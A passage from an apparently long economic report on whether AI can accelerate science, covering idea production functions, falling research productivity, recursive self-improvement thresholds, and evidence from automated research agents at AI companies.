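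The chance of any two people applying together rose from 0.16% to 0.28%. One session with 40 people contains 780 possible pairs, so it would create about one extra joint application. The session would take 60 hours of scientists' time in total, which is little for a university that wants more collaboration. Astronomers reported spending about twice that as lead investigators on a single proposal.

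The effect was larger for scientists in the same specialty. They worked for the same institution and could have looked each other up at any time, so even within a specialty researchers evidently know little about possible partners. But the result also means that a short conversation helps least with collaborations between specialties, which are the hardest to start. A radiologist can see within minutes how another radiologist might help, while two people with little common vocabulary may need much longer to discover that they have a problem in common.

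### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

Research that combines distant ideas still needs funding. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at a leading medical school to see how reviewers respond to novelty. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 scores. They measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many of its pairs of medical keywords had never appeared together in the literature.

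Reviewers gave lower scores to very novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Specialists may notice more flaws in familiar work, while reviewers from other fields may give it the benefit of the doubt. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the results are more consistent with limits on reviewers' judgement than with self-interest.

The evidence about expertise is stronger than the evidence about novelty, because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random but novelty was not. Some of the novel proposals may have been worse, and the scores don't measure how the research would have turned out. If reviewers were right to score novel proposals lower, a funder that favoured novelty would waste money.

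Funding data from the Australian Research Council show a similar pattern. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) examined 18,476 proposals submitted to the council over five years, including those it rejected. Applicants had to give codes for their research fields, which Bromham and colleagues used to calculate how far apart the fields were in the official classification. A proposal joining two branches of chemistry therefore counted as less interdisciplinary than one joining chemistry and history. Proposals that joined more distant fields were less likely to be funded, even after allowing for the main field, the number of applicants and the type of university.

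This is an observational study, so it can't prove that reviewers were unfair. Interdisciplinary proposals may be harder to write well, or may more often come from people who know one of their fields poorly. The pivot penalty suggests the second problem is real. But whether or not the reviewers are right, scientists who expect a lower chance of funding have a reason to stay in one field. A funder can change that by reserving money for interdisciplinary work or choosing reviewers who between them know all the fields involved.

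### Which barriers an automated reader would remove

Of the barriers between fields, a machine would most clearly remove the limit on how much one person can read and remember. The Soviet evidence suggests that this limit does restrict people, because mathematicians specialised further when they had more to learn. A program can search all the literature for links between articles, which King considers especially suitable work for machines. People also struggle to recognise which of many possible links is worth pursuing. Swanson had his own illnesses to guide him. Current language models may not be much better at choosing links than a typical researcher, because, as Artiles and colleagues argue, they keep returning to ideas already popular in a field.

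A program could also make searching much easier. It does not depend on an indexer having thought of the right heading, and it could suggest collaborators without asking 40 people to spend an evening together. Part of this gain has long been available, but *Rediscovering Don Swanson* (Smalheiser, 2017) reports that most scientists have not heard of Arrowsmith and similar tools, which are free. A program also cannot find what nobody has published, and scientists pass on much of what they know, including which experiments failed, in conversation with students and colleagues.

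Programs that read across fields don't change how scientists are rewarded. A program can propose an unpopular combination of ideas without risk, but the scientists who would have to test it have careers to protect and would still submit it to the same kind of reviewers. A funder could let programs review proposals, but programs trained on past decisions might well copy the reviewers' dislike of novelty.

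More proposals would also make it harder to choose which to test. Suppose a program examines every pairing of 4,000 existing drugs with 100 diseases, which is 400,000 pairs, and that 400 of them would help patients. If it identifies 90% of these and wrongly recommends just 1% of the rest, it will recommend 360 useful treatments and about 4,000 useless ones. Testing them all in trials as small as the one on fish oil would require about 140,000 patients, and most of the trials would be too small to give a clear answer.

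## What growth models say about the limits

In the growth models that best fit historical data, long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows rather than on its size. A one-off increase in the number of researchers, human or artificial, makes technology better than it would have been but speeds up its growth only temporarily. The size of the gain depends on a few numbers that economists estimate from past data, and on whether extra thinking can make up for the parts of research that do not speed up.

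### The idea production function

Under Romer's equation, Ȧ = ω × A × S, doubling the number of scientists doubles the growth rate of knowledge for ever. A more general **idea production function** allows for two kinds of diminishing returns:

Ȧ ÷ A = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

The left side is the growth rate of A, the stock of knowledge, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity. S is research effort and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for researchers pursuing the same idea. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers produces only 1.7 times as many new ideas. The exponent β describes how ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If β is 2.4, doubling A cuts the growth rate that the same researchers achieve to about a fifth. With λ = 1 and β = 0, the formula is the same as Romer's.

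The long-run growth rate follows in three steps.

1. Growth is steady only if the right side of the equation stays constant.
2. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, S^λ grows at rate λn. If knowledge grows at rate g, A^(−β) shrinks at rate βg.
3. The two must cancel out, so λn = βg, which gives g = λn ÷ β.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and growth in researchers of 4% a year. Long-run growth is then 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. The world's research workforce has recently grown by 4.4% a year, and at that rate long-run growth would be about 1.4%.

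The number of researchers affects the level of technology, although it does not appear in this result. On a steady path, A is proportional to S^(λ/β), or S^0.31 with these values. A world with Denmark's density of researchers would have about six times as many as now, and its technology would eventually be about 75% more productive than it would otherwise be. At 1.25% a year, that equals about 45 years of growth.

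### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

Most papers on economic growth in the decade before 2017 still assumed that β was zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption. It defined research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the research effort behind it. If β were zero and λ were one, this ratio would stay constant.

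"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing R&D spending by the average earnings of men with a college degree. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired. A firm that spends $10 million on R&D when these graduates earn an average of $100,000 counts as having 100 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment. For the whole US economy, the paper uses the national accounts' figure for investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, music, books and films.

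By this measure, American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Total factor productivity growth fell by a little under half over the same period, so research productivity fell 41-fold.

The best-documented case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant R&D of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, and found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. The increase ranges from 8 to 26 times depending on which spending is included.

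| What improves | Fall in research productivity per year |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 6.8% |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% |
| Survival of cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Number of new drugs approved | 3.5% |
| Performance of individual firms, on average | about 10% |
| Total factor productivity, whole US economy | 5.1% |

The figure for drugs comes from a summary by MIT Sloan. Among individual firms, research productivity fell in more than 85% of the sample.

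Research productivity falls by 5.1% a year, so it halves roughly every 13 years. Research effort must therefore double every 13 years to keep growth constant, as The Register reported in *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Research effort has grown more slowly than that.

| Series | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Needed for constant US growth | 13 years |
| US effective researchers, 1930s to 2000s | 16 years |
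| US researchers counted by occupation, 1960–2017 | 22 years |
| World's FTE researchers, 2015–2023 | 16 years |

Only the first two rows measure the same thing in the same place, and the gap between them matches the fall in American growth. The world figure counts people instead of money, and many of the new researchers are in China, where some help firms catch up with foreign technology instead of extending it. American growth also depends on research done in other countries, so no single country's count of researchers is quite the right measure.

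The 13-year requirement also applies only to the past average growth rate, which these estimates imply was about 1.65% a year. When knowledge grows more slowly, the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises more slowly. To sustain growth of 1.25%, research effort would have to double only about every 18 years, and the world's research workforce is currently growing fast enough to do that.

### Objections to the measurements

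Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. A chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so each later doubling added far more transistors. If research output were measured as the number of transistors added each year, the average researcher would have become more than 100,000 times as productive. Percentage growth is the better measure for living standards because people judge a rise in income by its proportion. But the finding does not mean that researchers have fewer insights than before.

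The choice of input matters just as much in medicine. According to MIT Sloan, Bloom and colleagues found that the years of life saved from cancer per published study had fallen by a factor of only 1.2 since the 1970s. Per clinical trial, they had fallen by a factor of 4.8. Productivity had even risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s. The evidence for falling productivity is therefore weaker in medicine than in chips, where every way of counting gives a large fall.

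Early R&D may also be missing from the records, in which case effort rose less than it seems to have. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this error by including firms that have since disappeared, such as Fairchild. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the chip industry's R&D in 1971, and counting Intel alone would have produced an apparent 347-fold fall in productivity.

Less able researchers usually earn less, so dividing spending by a wage already gives them less weight. But the wage used is that of the average graduate, and graduates may have become less able as more people went to college. If so, the wage rose more slowly than it would have for graduates of constant ability, and the growth in research effort is overstated. Bloom and colleagues found similar results when they used GDP per person instead of the wage. But Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that the average ability of American researchers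 has roughly halved since 1960 suggests that the problem could be larger.

Another objection is that researchers may have spread out over more products. If twice as many researchers work on twice as many products, each product gets as much research as before, so growth stays constant even though no researcher has become less productive. This could explain the figures for the whole economy but not those for chips or corn, which is why Bloom and colleagues studied single products.

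### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

Bloom and colleagues relate research spending directly to growth, without separating the steps in between. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) examines two steps separately, first how many patents firms get from their R&D and then how patents relate to growth. It uses data on patenting by all American firms over 45 years.

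The average number of patents per unit of R&D rose, and patenting showed no systematic decline after accounting for research inputs. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The growth that firms achieved apart from patent growth declined. On this evidence, the slowdown came from something other than the supply of inventions.

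Patents are an imperfect count of ideas. If firms have started to patent smaller inventions, patents per researcher could rise while good ideas became rarer. But smaller inventions should also do less for productivity, and Fort and colleagues found no weakening in the link between patents and productivity. That link is only a correlation, since a firm doing well for other reasons may both patent more and grow faster.

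An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. New firms might find it harder to win customers from established ones, for example, or good methods might spread more slowly between firms.

Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the disagreement matters for automation. If Bloom and colleagues are right, enough new researchers can restore growth, and AI could supply them. If Fort and colleagues are right, those researchers might produce many patents but little extra growth, because the obstacle lies in markets and firms. Both could be partly right, since chip makers do need more researchers than they used to for each doubling of chip density.

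### A shrinking population

The forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* notes that growth has accelerated over most of history, and infers that people's ability to find ideas has usually improved faster than ideas have become harder to find. Population growth could explain much of this, since more people can have more ideas. By the same reasoning, the outlook for growth is bleak if population falls.

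The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while their share of it rises. Once the share stops rising, n in the formula equals the population growth rate. If the number of researchers then stays constant, knowledge keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With the values above, its growth rate falls from 1.25% to 0.3% a year over a century.

Charles Jones showed that a shrinking population leads to something worse than slow growth. If the number of researchers falls by d per cent a year, each generation adds fewer ideas than the last, and the additions sum to a finite total. Starting from growth of g₀, knowledge can never exceed

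(1 + βg₀ ÷ λd)^(1/β)

times its present level. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, this limit is 5^0.42, or about 2. Technology would not quite double before growth in living standards stopped.

Even if ideas did not become harder to find (β = 0, as in Romer's equation), technology would still level off at about 3.5 times its present level. This assumes that ideas come only from people and that the share of people who do research cannot rise for ever. But the share can rise for a long time. If the population shrank by 1% a year while the share of researchers worldwide rose gradually to Denmark's level, the number of researchers would stay constant for about 180 years.

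### Machines that do part of the research

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed what happens when machines take over research tasks. Economists who study how AI could speed up its own development still build on that work, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

In a simplified weak-link model of research, if machines do 90% of the tasks at no cost, the same people can concentrate on the remaining 10%, and research effort rises tenfold. Under the idea production function, this eventually makes technology about twice as productive as it would have been (10^0.31 ≈ 2), but long-run growth returns to its old rate.

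Growth stays higher only if machines keep taking over tasks. Suppose the share left to people shrinks by 4% a year while the number of researchers grows by 4%. Effective effort then grows by about 8% a year, and long-run growth doubles to 2.5%. After 50 years people would do 13% of the tasks they do now, and after a century less than 2%. Throughout, all human researchers would work on the tasks that machines cannot do, and those tasks would limit how fast everything else could advance.

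The outcome can change completely once machines do every task. If better technology makes the machines better in the same proportion, A can take the place of S in the idea production function:

Ȧ ÷ A = α × A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, each advance speeds up the next and growth accelerates without limit, but if λ is smaller, growth fades. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes this as a contest between diminishing returns and self-improvement. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, diminishing returns are much stronger. But a more productive economy can also afford more machines, and the effort they add can make growth accelerate even when self-improvement alone is too weak.

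How much science gains from an improvement in one task depends on how the tasks combine. Agrawal and colleagues divide science into choosing questions, having ideas, designing tests and carrying them out, and they multiply the productivity of the four stages together. In such a model, AI that makes designing tests ten times as productive makes science as a whole ten times as productive, even if nothing else improves. Agrawal and colleagues warn that any stage can become a bottleneck, but multiplication captures only part of this, because a weak stage lowers total output without setting a limit on what the other stages can add.

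### Ten million times more thinking

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research effort to grow so much that diminishing returns hardly matter. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. When they wrote in 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would support 25 times as many AI researchers each year. That is an increase of 2,400%, 600 times the 4% a year growth in human researchers.

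They then ask how much effort it would take to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Progress would have to be ten times as fast, which, with λ at 0.75, requires an immediate increase in effort by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. The difficulty of finding new ideas would then also rise ten times as fast, so effort would have to keep growing by 40% a year instead of 4%. That growth multiplies effort by another 29 over ten years, bringing it to roughly 620 times its original level (21.5 × 29).

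Their conservative scenario far exceeds this. It begins when AI contributes as much to research as people do, and assumes that the computing power used to train models has stopped growing. Each year, algorithms still improve 2.5-fold and the chips for running models double, so effort grows fivefold a year and ten-million-fold in a decade. (Elsewhere they give ten billion for a similar case, but the rates in their table multiply out to ten million.) They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress in the decade, so even in this very optimistic case, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 30 times as fast on average.

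The calculation first assumes that thinking is the only input. To allow for laboratories, MacAskill and Moorhouse then multiply thinking and physical inputs together, with weights of 70% and 30%. The 70% is roughly labour's share of R&D spending. Even if laboratories did not grow at all, a tenfold speed-up would then need only 3.7 times as much thinking as in the first calculation. The result would be very different if the two inputs had the same shares but combined as weak links, so that the scarcer one held back progress.

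| How thinking and fixed laboratories combine | Rise in research effort | Eventual gain, in years of growth at 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Only thinking counts | 10,000,000-fold | about 400 |
| Multiplied, with weights of 70% and 30% | about 80,000-fold | about 280 |
| Weak links, with shares of 70% and 30% | at most 3.3-fold | about 30 |

All three rows start from the same ten-million-fold increase in thinking, so the forecast of a century of progress in a decade depends mainly on how far thinking can replace experiments. We can't work that out from R&D budgets, because all three cases are consistent with labour being about 70% of spending today, at least if we take the first to mean that researchers could learn to do without laboratories.

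MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect a lot of substitution. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, run simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing a single experiment. Investors would also build more laboratories. And fast progress in mathematics or computer science could raise the average even if particle physics made none. They acknowledge in a footnote that this last argument is weaker for living standards, because a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy.

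They also consider a model in which extra researchers work on tasks that are increasingly hard to do in parallel. In this model, ten million times the effort speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find, and they accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. However, λ might be closer to one for machines than for people, because an extra copy of a program is as able as the first.

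The comparison starts from parity, the point at which AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast that AI will probably reach parity within 20 years.

### Feedback inside AI research

Machines are most likely to speed up their own improvement in AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether this effect is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating. In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency. If new methods halve the computation needed to train a model of given ability, A doubles. Better algorithms lead to more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if A grows faster and faster while the number of people and computers stays constant. That requires the product of three numbers to exceed one.

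1. The return to research is the percentage by which A eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It equals λ ÷ β. For the whole economy it was about 0.3 with the values above. In AI, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1.
2. The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Tripling A therefore adds about seven points.
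3. The response of research effort to capability is the increase in effort that one extra point brings. It is the least certain of the three.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the record of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach it.

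The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and people account for only part of the inputs to AI research. The fourfold gain also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose score may not match that of Opus 4.8. But an average over this period could hide a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

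The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below 9%. If algorithms improve only 2.5-fold a year, as another study found for large models, the threshold is 18%. In a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

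A loop below the threshold still speeds up research. At 9% per point, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 0.56%. If that response stayed constant, any gain from extra people or computers would eventually grow to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times its size without the loop.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even. This is compatible with the 9%, because they consider what happens after AI has fully replaced human AI researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps those researchers now.

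Even a loop above the threshold could stall. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs, so a shortage of computers could hold back any number of AI researchers. AI might also improve only some of the algorithms. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, cutting one's use to zero only doubles efficiency, and all further progress then depends on the other. And some new algorithms work well only with very large amounts of computing, so better methods may be of little use until companies build more data centres.

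The model also separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think progress in narrow abilities is more likely to accelerate in the near term. The acceleration would probably help most where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in software and mathematics.

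## What trials of automated researchers show

Tens of thousands of automated researchers are now at work, and they can take a study from hypothesis to manuscript in less than a day. They have probably sped up AI development, by a factor of about two at one company. Outside AI research, they have clearly increased the number of papers and analyses, but the evidence that they have increased reliable knowledge is much weaker. Many of the figures come from companies that build these systems, and outsiders can check few of them.

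### Thirty thousand agents at one company

Anthropic has published figures on how many automated workers it uses. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. If that many ran all year, they would work

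30,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ 263 million hours.

This is under 2% of the hours the world's researchers work in a year, and about as many as 150,000 people work full time. Matching the 21 billion hours that people spent on research in 2023 would take 80 times as many agents. The trends that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would allow the number of agents to grow 25-fold a year, and at that rate it would grow 80-fold in about 16 months.

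But an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that most of the agents' jobs are short. A program that reviews their work afterwards flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in 1,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The program therefore reviews 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If these all came from the 30,000 agents, which together work about five million hours a week, the average transcript would cover three to six minutes of work. The average is longer if the program also monitors agents on other platforms. Many of these short jobs may be checks, repeats or failed attempts.

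Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

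These ratings come from Anthropic's internal records, such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26% needed no human time and the other 74% took as long as before, the company would do only about 1.35 times as much research (1 ÷ 0.74). In practice, people still supervise the 26%, but AI also helps them with most of the rest, so the real gain could be smaller or larger.

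### How much faster AI research has become

METR has tried to measure the gain from outside. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, at the company's invitation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that its researchers reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

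| Measure of the speed-up at Anthropic | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in test scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times |
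| Employees' estimates a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the whole increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

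Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their research. He also agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though he thought the exact amount was hard to determine.

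The employees' estimates are much higher than the measured speed-up. With λ at 0.75, as in the growth models, raising the pace of progress from 1.2 to 1.9 would take less than twice as much research effort, not 12 times as much. Timing explains part of the gap, because the 12-fold estimate applies only to people using the newest internal model, while the test scores cover a whole year. Employees may also be overestimating. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

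Even accurate estimates of productivity would not show how much faster research advances, because a programmer who works 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. Experts disagree widely about how much a given productivity gain speeds up research. Anthropic, having observed a fourfold gain, once estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if people could work about five times as fast. A 12-fold gain would be far more than enough by that guess, but far below the 40-fold gain in Anthropic's estimate.

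Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August the company did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. If a company and a reviewer with extensive access to its data can disagree about whether research has doubled in speed, precise claims about speed-ups elsewhere deserve little trust.

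### Half a day without a break

Programs do not tire, so the length of a run is limited mainly by cost and by the errors that build up in it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR measures how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, so the model itself may need much less time.

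Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a goal, then alternates between analysing data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses for up to 12 hours. It reads about 1,500 papers in a run, while an American academic reads about 264 a year. Scientists who checked its reports judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. If errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on three such statements has only about a 50% chance that all three are accurate (0.794³ ≈ 0.5).

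Edison's collaborators estimated that one long run did as much work as they would have done in six months, but nobody timed a person doing it. The estimate may also reflect the volume of work more than its value. Reading 1,500 papers at half an hour each would take 750 hours, or almost six months of a 1,600-hour working year, but a specialist would skip most of those papers.

AI agents still seem to need human help often on long tasks, judging by OpenAI's own figures. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people intervened in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to the news site Help Net Security, so agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. A few minutes of help may still save many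 hours of work, but a project that may need help at any moment cannot simply be left unattended overnight.

A company called Explore Science let agents run studies on human volunteers. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes three psychology studies on how people remember and imagine what they see. The system proposed hypotheses, designed the experiment, collected data online from 288 people, wrote the analysis and produced manuscripts. Each study took about 17 hours of processing, including programming sessions of more than eight hours.

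All three studies found little or no relationship between the things they measured. In the first, people who remembered images precisely were no better than others at mentally rotating shapes. The system attributed this to a known problem with such tests. A task that affects almost everyone in the same way gives reliable averages, but individuals may differ too little for a correlation to show. If so, the study is weak evidence about whether the two abilities are related.

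Wehr and colleagues say the system's reasoning and methods were comparable to those of experienced researchers, but that it handled concepts and theory less well. Most of them work for the system's developer, so they were assessing their own company's product. People also chose the field and supplied tests that other psychologists had already validated. Only the first of the three studies collected new data, and the other two analysed data from the same 288 people. The trial therefore shows that agents can complete routine studies, but it doesn't show that they can find worthwhile research questions.

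### Outside judgements of whole projects

AI systems have become very good at repeating computational work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. These systems could help with the shortage of replication that King describes, at least by catching errors in analysis. Checking the original measurements would still require repeating the experiment.

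In 2025, reviewers for a machine learning workshop also gave an original, entirely AI-generated manuscript scores high enough for acceptance (cited in Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*). Workshops are usually less selective than the main conference, and a single success does not show how many manuscripts failed.

In a more demanding test, scientists judged AI agents' work on questions the scientists had studied themselves. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers, so that they could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went similarly.

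Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer models have appeared since. The authors may also have judged the agents harshly for taking a different approach from their own. But machine learning should be among the easiest fields for agents, because its experiments run on computers and the people who build agents know the field well. If agents can do all the engineering there and still not produce an acceptable paper, the hard part is deciding what to test and what the results mean.

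More recent models have the same trouble with ordinary professional work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR's estimate of a doubled pace relies on capability scores like these, and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress on less well-defined research could be slower.

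In mathematics, a computer can sometimes replace the outside judge. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. When there is a Lean proof, a person still has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the manuscript's claim, and decide whether the theorem is interesting.

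If a mathematician needed one 40-hour week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 18 years of full-time work. Lean greatly reduces this work where a formal proof exists, so mathematics can handle more automated research than most fields can. How much the model added to mathematics will depend on how many of its results pass checking and are then used by mathematicians, which the number of manuscripts doesn't measure.

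### Whether AI broadens research

Automated scientists can read far more widely than people, but the largest study of AI in science found that papers using AI covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Hao and colleagues, who published the study in *Nature* in 2026, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers applied AI methods. They placed the papers on a map with similar topics close together, then compared how much of it the AI papers and the other papers covered.

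According to Castellacci and colleagues' summary of the results, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations, or roughly 60% more citations per paper. But the range of topics was 4.63% smaller, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Research that used AI moved towards the subjects with the most data.

The gains for individuals probably overstate AI's effect, because able and well-funded scientists may adopt new methods sooner and would have published more anyway. The narrowing is also small compared with the increase in output, so a method that triples the number of papers could still increase the total number of topics studied, even if each group of papers covers a slightly narrower range of topics.

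The result applies mainly to AI used as a tool. The papers go back several decades, so in most of them people chose the question and used AI to classify images or predict a quantity. An automated scientist might behave differently, because its operator could instruct it to look for neglected subjects, but it would still need data and would find most of it in the same places.

Other research suggests that AI papers are individually more original. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, examined more than a million papers and counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and highly cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to be in the most creative tenth. If about 10% of other papers are in that group, about 15% to 20% of AI papers are.

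The kind of originality depended on how scientists used AI. Those who applied existing AI models to their own problems had the largest gains in unusual combinations of earlier work, while those who adapted the models to their field more often introduced new terms, which Ding and colleagues treat as a sign of new concepts. This suggests unmodified models mainly help people recombine what is already known.

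As with generalist teams, part of the gain in unusual combinations may come from how they are measured. A geologist who uses machine learning will cite computer science even if the idea is routine. Ding and colleagues also include only papers with ten-year citation figures, which are complete only for papers published by about 2015, years before chatbots appeared.

Both studies can be right. If thousands of scientists apply the same AI method to the best-known dataset in their field, each paper may combine two fields in a new way while the papers as a group cover fewer subjects. The same could happen with automated scientists that read everything but choose problems in similar ways.

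Language models seem more likely to make research less varied. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of 2.1 million preprints in which researchers who adopted language models produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on field and background. The gains were especially large for non-native English speakers, which suggests that help with writing explains much of the increase. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study of applications to the National Institutes of Health in which proposals written with AI were more likely to win funding but differed less from earlier research.

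Copies of a program are also less independent than people. Castellacci and colleagues report that errors by leading models from four companies had correlations above 0.8 in physics and chemistry, where 1 would mean that the models always erred together. This matters when several models check the same claim. If N judges have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their judgements removes as much error as

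N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

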